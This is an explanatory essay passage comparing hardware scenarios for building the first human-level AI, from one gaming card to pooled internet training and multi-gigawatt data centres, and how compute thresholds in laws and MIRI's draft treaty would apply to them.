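A much better method could make up for some of this. Suppose a small project finds one that lets each chip run a thousand times as many AI researchers, and its larger rival doesn't know about it. The two projects then have equal amounts of research labour, but the small one still has a thousandth of the compute for experiments. If labour and compute are weighted equally, its research output would be 0.2% of its rival's at an elasticity of 0.5, 3% at 1 and 27% at 2, so it would improve its software more slowly in all three cases.

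The small project would do much better if the new method also cut the computation needed for training by a factor of a thousand. It could then run as many full-size experiments as its rival, and the version of Whitfill and Wu's formula least favourable to a laboratory short of chips would put the two on equal terms. Byrnes expects this kind of method, with ten H100s being enough to train a human-level AI. The small project would keep its advantage only until the larger one learned the method and used it on a thousand times as many chips.

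## Which scenarios, from one computer to many data centres, are taken seriously today?

By late 2026, most prominent forecasts predicted that a large company would reach human-level AI first, using hardware spread over several data centres. Few people still expected it to come from a home computer. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think today's language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He disagrees with that view and cites no survey for the figure, but forecasters and governments have mostly made the same assumption as the people he describes.

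### One computer or a small cluster

Byrnes thinks one gaming card could be enough even for training, if somebody discovers a method that learns like the brain. His main reason for expecting such a method is that people can do things language models can't. A group of people can start a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from any other kind of intelligence. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control gets much better at it within hours. Byrnes believes language models will never carry out projects like building such a company on their own, and he expects to find out fairly soon. If one did, it would be strong evidence against his view.

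People can already run capable models on one gaming card, and these models are usually 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones. But they are trained in data centres, and nobody has trained a comparable general model from scratch on one card.

Language models might also discover the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts this, and expects them to be useful research tools as search engines are. If language models did discover the method, the companies with the most chips would probably find it first, even if the method itself needed very little hardware.

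The small-cluster scenario is easier to defend than the single-card one. Cannell expects training to need a thousand data-centre chips. At $2 an hour each, renting them would cost about $17.5 million a year, which many start-ups could raise. A project of this size could succeed even if Byrnes's practical estimate of ten H100s were a hundred times too low. AlexNet and the Transformer both came from modest hardware, but no team with a thousand chips or fewer has since led the field in general ability.

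### Many sites pooled over the internet

Volunteers or small companies could also combine their computers, but sending data between them is slow. When several machines train one model, they usually exchange results after every step so that each makes the same change to its copy of the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, this requires sending at least 200 GB per step. That would take 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, while the calculations for a step might take a few seconds.

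Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"):

1. Every site starts with a copy of the same model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for about 500 steps.
3. It then sends the others the total change in each parameter.
4. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again.

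The 200 GB now has to be sent once every 500 steps, which averages 3.2 seconds of transfer time per step. A later version compresses each number to four bits, cutting this to 0.8 seconds, and sends the parameters in batches while training continues.

In the original experiments, models trained this way on eight groups of chips did as well as models trained on chips that communicated at every step. These models had at most 400 million parameters. Google researchers later tested models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that the method worked better as the models grew, though dividing the work among more sites made the results slightly worse.

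Prime Intellect, a start-up, used DiLoCo in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. By the usual formula, the training took 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026 Covenant AI announced a 72-billion-parameter model, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who communicated over ordinary internet connections. Its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than was used for GPT-3 but only about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

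In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for the largest runs of any kind. If both rates continued, pooled runs would catch up in five years. That seems unlikely, because the early runs were tiny and a large one needs many participants. Matching Grok 4's training in 100 days would take about 700,000 RTX 4090s running at full speed. Each site also needs enough memory to hold the whole model, unless it uses a further method to divide the model. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that means at least 25 gaming cards per site, which excludes most people at home.

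Pooling separate computers works better for reinforcement learning, because each can attempt problems on its own and send back only the text of its attempts. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, but it started from a model that Alibaba had already trained.

The people running these projects want AI that no single company controls, and they may get useful models this way. They seem much less likely to reach human-level AI before companies that own far more of the same kind of chips.

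### One very large data centre

The largest data centres now hold more than a million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its speed relative to an H100. Epoch AI estimates the sites' power and computing capacity from satellite images, permits and company documents. The costs come from its *AI data centers updates* (2026) and its pages on individual sites.

| Site | Main users | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost |
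|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | About $47 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, as planned for 2028 | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 4,528,000 | $85.7 billion |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Colossus 2. Its cost is scaled up from the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives for the site at 946 MW. The Wisconsin figures are from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026). All four figures are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That ranking, dated 6 November, still listed New Carlisle first.

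If its chips did useful work at 35% of their 16-bit speed, Colossus 2 could repeat GPT-4's training in about 11 hours and Grok 4's in 11 days. In 100 days it could do about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times the amount used to train Grok 4. These figures assume that the whole site trains one model, but three companies use it and some of its chips may be serving customers. The size of a data centre therefore sets only an upper limit on the size of the training runs inside it.

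According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The Wisconsin site's planned capacity in May 2028 would be about three times that of Colossus 2 in November 2026, which implies a doubling every 11 months. Growth will therefore slow unless companies enlarge their plans, as they have often done.

A giant data centre is taken seriously because larger training runs have reliably produced better models, and companies could keep scaling up without a new method. But nobody knows whether this will lead to human-level AI. Companies have also learned to connect several data centres, so even people who expect scaling to work have less reason to insist on a single site than they did a few years ago.

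### A company or state with several data centres

Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across more than one data centre. Microsoft has since linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fibre network so that they can work on the same training run. These links are far faster than the home connections that pooled projects depend on. In 2025 Epoch AI concluded that a 10-gigawatt training run across about two dozen sites in the United States would be technically feasible, and that the network would add only a small part of the cost.

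Having several sites is even more useful for running AIs that do research, because they can mostly work independently. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, NVIDIA's at Colossus 2 and Google's at Lake Mariner in New York State. It would be hard to train one model on all three kinds of chip at once, but a company can give each site different work.

This is also where most of the money is going. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the annual figure at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. Quartz (2026) reports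 that OpenAI's Stargate programme had about seven gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of over $400 billion by May 2026.

Bank of America expects spending by the largest data-centre companies to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). But 52% of fund managers in the bank's November survey expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after such investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. If customers don't start paying enough to cover these costs, the largest projects could stop growing well before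 they run out of electricity or chips.

A government could also pay. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop human-level AI. Epoch AI calculated that if America spent the same share of its GDP on such a programme as it did on Apollo at its peak, it could buy about 27 million H100-equivalents and do a training run of roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. No government has started anything of that size. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private companies' machines had outgrown those of governments and universities.

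China is the other state people usually have in mind, but its known sites are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and Alibaba's at Zhangbei about 130,000, each less than a tenth of Colossus 2. China could combine many such sites, though American export controls limit how many advanced chips its companies can buy.

### How large training runs could be by 2030

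In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated the largest training run that each of four possible shortages would allow.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ | One site of 1–5 gigawatts, or linked sites with 2–45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | About 100 million H100-equivalents available for one run |
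| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | Developers use pictures, sound and video as well as text |
| Delays | 10³¹ | Training steps have to follow one another, and each takes a minimum time |

These are middle estimates, and most of the ranges are wide. The range for data runs from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³², largely because nobody knows how much a model can learn from a video compared with a page of text. Electricity is the tightest limit, and it allows a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

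The assumption about electricity has held up well so far. At least one site already has more than a gigawatt, and the Wisconsin site should have more than two by 2028. But even at its planned size, the Wisconsin site would need about two years for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if it ran at 35% of its 8-bit speed. A developer that wanted to finish in a few months would need several such sites or much better chips. Epoch AI estimated what would be technically possible, and it expected developers to spend hundreds of billions of dollars only if earlier models convinced them it was worthwhile.

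The limit on data may also matter less than it appeared to in 2024. Reinforcement learning lets developers use more compute without finding more text, though many kinds of work lack problems whose answers a computer can check.

### The scenarios compared

| Hardware | Who takes it seriously for the first human-level AI | Best evidence for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer machine | Byrnes, given a new method | The brain learns with little energy and data | Nobody has found the method |
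| Small cluster, up to about 1,000 chips | Byrnes and Cannell, and some founders of small laboratories | AlexNet and the Transformer needed little hardware | Large companies can copy a good idea and scale it up |
| Sites pooled over the internet | Some supporters of open AI | DiLoCo cuts communication about 500-fold | The largest run used a thousandth of Grok 4's compute |
| One very large data centre | Many people who expect scaling to continue | Larger runs have produced better models | Scaling may not lead to human-level AI, and several sites can do more |
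| A company or state with several | The AI Futures Project and most large developers | Current spending, and AI that already helps with research | Money or electricity may run out first |

The second and last rows could both be partly right if a small team discovers a method and a large company is the first to use it on a big enough scale.

### What forecasts assume about hardware

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By late 2025 its data centres across the country have the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, have cost $100 billion and draw two gigawatts. The company has trained one model with 10²⁷ FLOP and is building the capacity for 10²⁸. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of an AI that programs better than any person, and they speed up the search for better algorithms. China responds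 by moving its researchers and new chips to a single site next to a nuclear power station.

The scenario was fairly close on hardware. OpenAI has said it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025. Training runs fell a little behind the scenario. *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about half the scenario's 10²⁷ FLOP, though the list could be missing a larger secret run.

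Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their dates more than their assumptions about hardware. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of programming roughly three years later than their previous model had. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their own estimates earlier by about a year and a half. In the new model, a leading company still has a large stock of chips, and AI programmers can only partly replace compute for experiments. An entirely new method that needed little compute would make both the dates and the hardware assumptions wrong.

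The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers it plausible that by 2030 AI progress will slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or become dramatically faster. It suggests, for example, that shortages of data or energy could slow progress and that AI could speed it up by helping with AI research. These scenarios mainly concern developers who already train very large models.

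### What the rules assume

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but may argue that the model doesn't belong in this category.

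In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and also covered clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 10²⁶ threshold also appears in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. California reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small project would avoid most of them even if it trained a model above the threshold.

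These laws require developers to provide information and take precautions but don't forbid large training runs. MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, wants to stop such runs. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only if inspectors could monitor them. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to register and accept monitoring.

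Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggested an even lower limit in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

The table compares these limits with the ten H100s that Byrnes thinks researchers would use to train a human-level AI.

| Rule or proposal | Limit | What ten H100s could do |
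|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked), California, New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reach it after about 320 years |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Reach it after about 32 years |
| MIRI's draft treaty, ban | 10²⁴ FLOP | Reach it after about 3 years |
| MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring of training | 10²² FLOP | Reach it after 12 days |
| MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring of hardware | More than 16 H100s | Stay below it |
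| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | More than 8 of the best chips of 2024 | Exceed it |

No existing law would cover the project Byrnes imagines. Under MIRI's draft, its developers would have to declare the training run, since two weeks on ten H100s comes to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, but nobody would monitor their chips to verify the declaration. The project would, however, exceed the limit in the book. If one gaming card were enough, a project could stay below all of these hardware limits. Cannell's thousand chips would be 60 times MIRI's hardware limit.

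### Lower caps, and doubts about caps

People who expect advanced AI to need little computing power have more reason to want low caps on it, because a high cap would not stop dangerous projects. Anthony Berglas made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, first drafted in 2008. He wrote that software was holding AI back, that a few clever insights might suddenly solve the problem, and that computers were already almost powerful enough. He therefore proposed limiting the production of more powerful computers, hoping to delay disaster by decades or centuries.

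The post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* tries to work out how low a cap on computer hardware would have to be to prevent AGI. It rates a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with 64 kilobytes of memory, as almost certainly safe because a normal human vocabulary would not fit in that memory. A Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, is rated probably safe because programmers have had that much computing power for decades without producing human-level AI. The post rates IBM's Watson, which reached 80 trillion FLOP/s in 2011, as probably dangerous.

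People could also connect many permitted computers, so the author would set the legal limit at least a thousand times below the dangerous level. A thousandth of Watson's speed is 80 billion FLOP/s, which almost any modern laptop exceeds. The author suggests that desktop computers should be much less powerful than a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small hobbyist computer.

Watson's place on the list depends partly on a mistake. The author calculates that it could have trained LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, in under a year, because Google used "123 TFLOPS for 57.7 days". That was the speed of one chip, and Google used 1,024. Google's own total of 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP would have taken Watson about 140 years. Correcting the mistake removes the main numerical reason for calling Watson dangerous, but doesn't show that it is safe, since a better method might need far less compute.

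Better algorithms cause a similar problem for less extreme caps. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today will need 10²² in two years. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to make publishing such research illegal. These restrictions would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can test an idea on a laptop instead of in a data centre that is visible from space.

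Byrnes draws a different conclusion from the same premise. He expects tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world to be able to train a superintelligence once the right method is known, so knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they run would be only slightly useful. Until the method is known, the important work would be researchers testing small models and publishing the results. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this work that the possibility isn't worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against large language models help the researchers he fears most, who can present their alternatives as safer.

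Supporters of compute thresholds reply that regulators can revise them. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and it is easier to measure than danger. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure and also designate a model trained with less compute if its abilities are comparable. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year.

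Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, so a regulator who wanted to watch only the leading models would raise the threshold, while one who wanted to keep covering the same abilities would lower it as better methods reduced the compute needed to reach them. A fixed threshold can miss important models. *Power & grid demand*, for example, puts GPT-5's training at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

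Revising thresholds should work reasonably well if dangerous abilities first appear in very large runs. Suppose the first such model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train. If the compute needed then falls 3- to 10-fold a year, someone could train an equally capable model with 10²² FLOP after 5 to 10 years. Governments would have that long to respond, though they would also have to stop people from copying the first model's parameters.

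They would have no such warning if the first version already needed little hardware. By the time anyone knew that the threshold was too high, the hardware would be in shops, offices and homes. A low cap already in place would help only if the method needed more than a handful of chips, and governments would have to accept the cap's drawbacks years before they had evidence that it was necessary.
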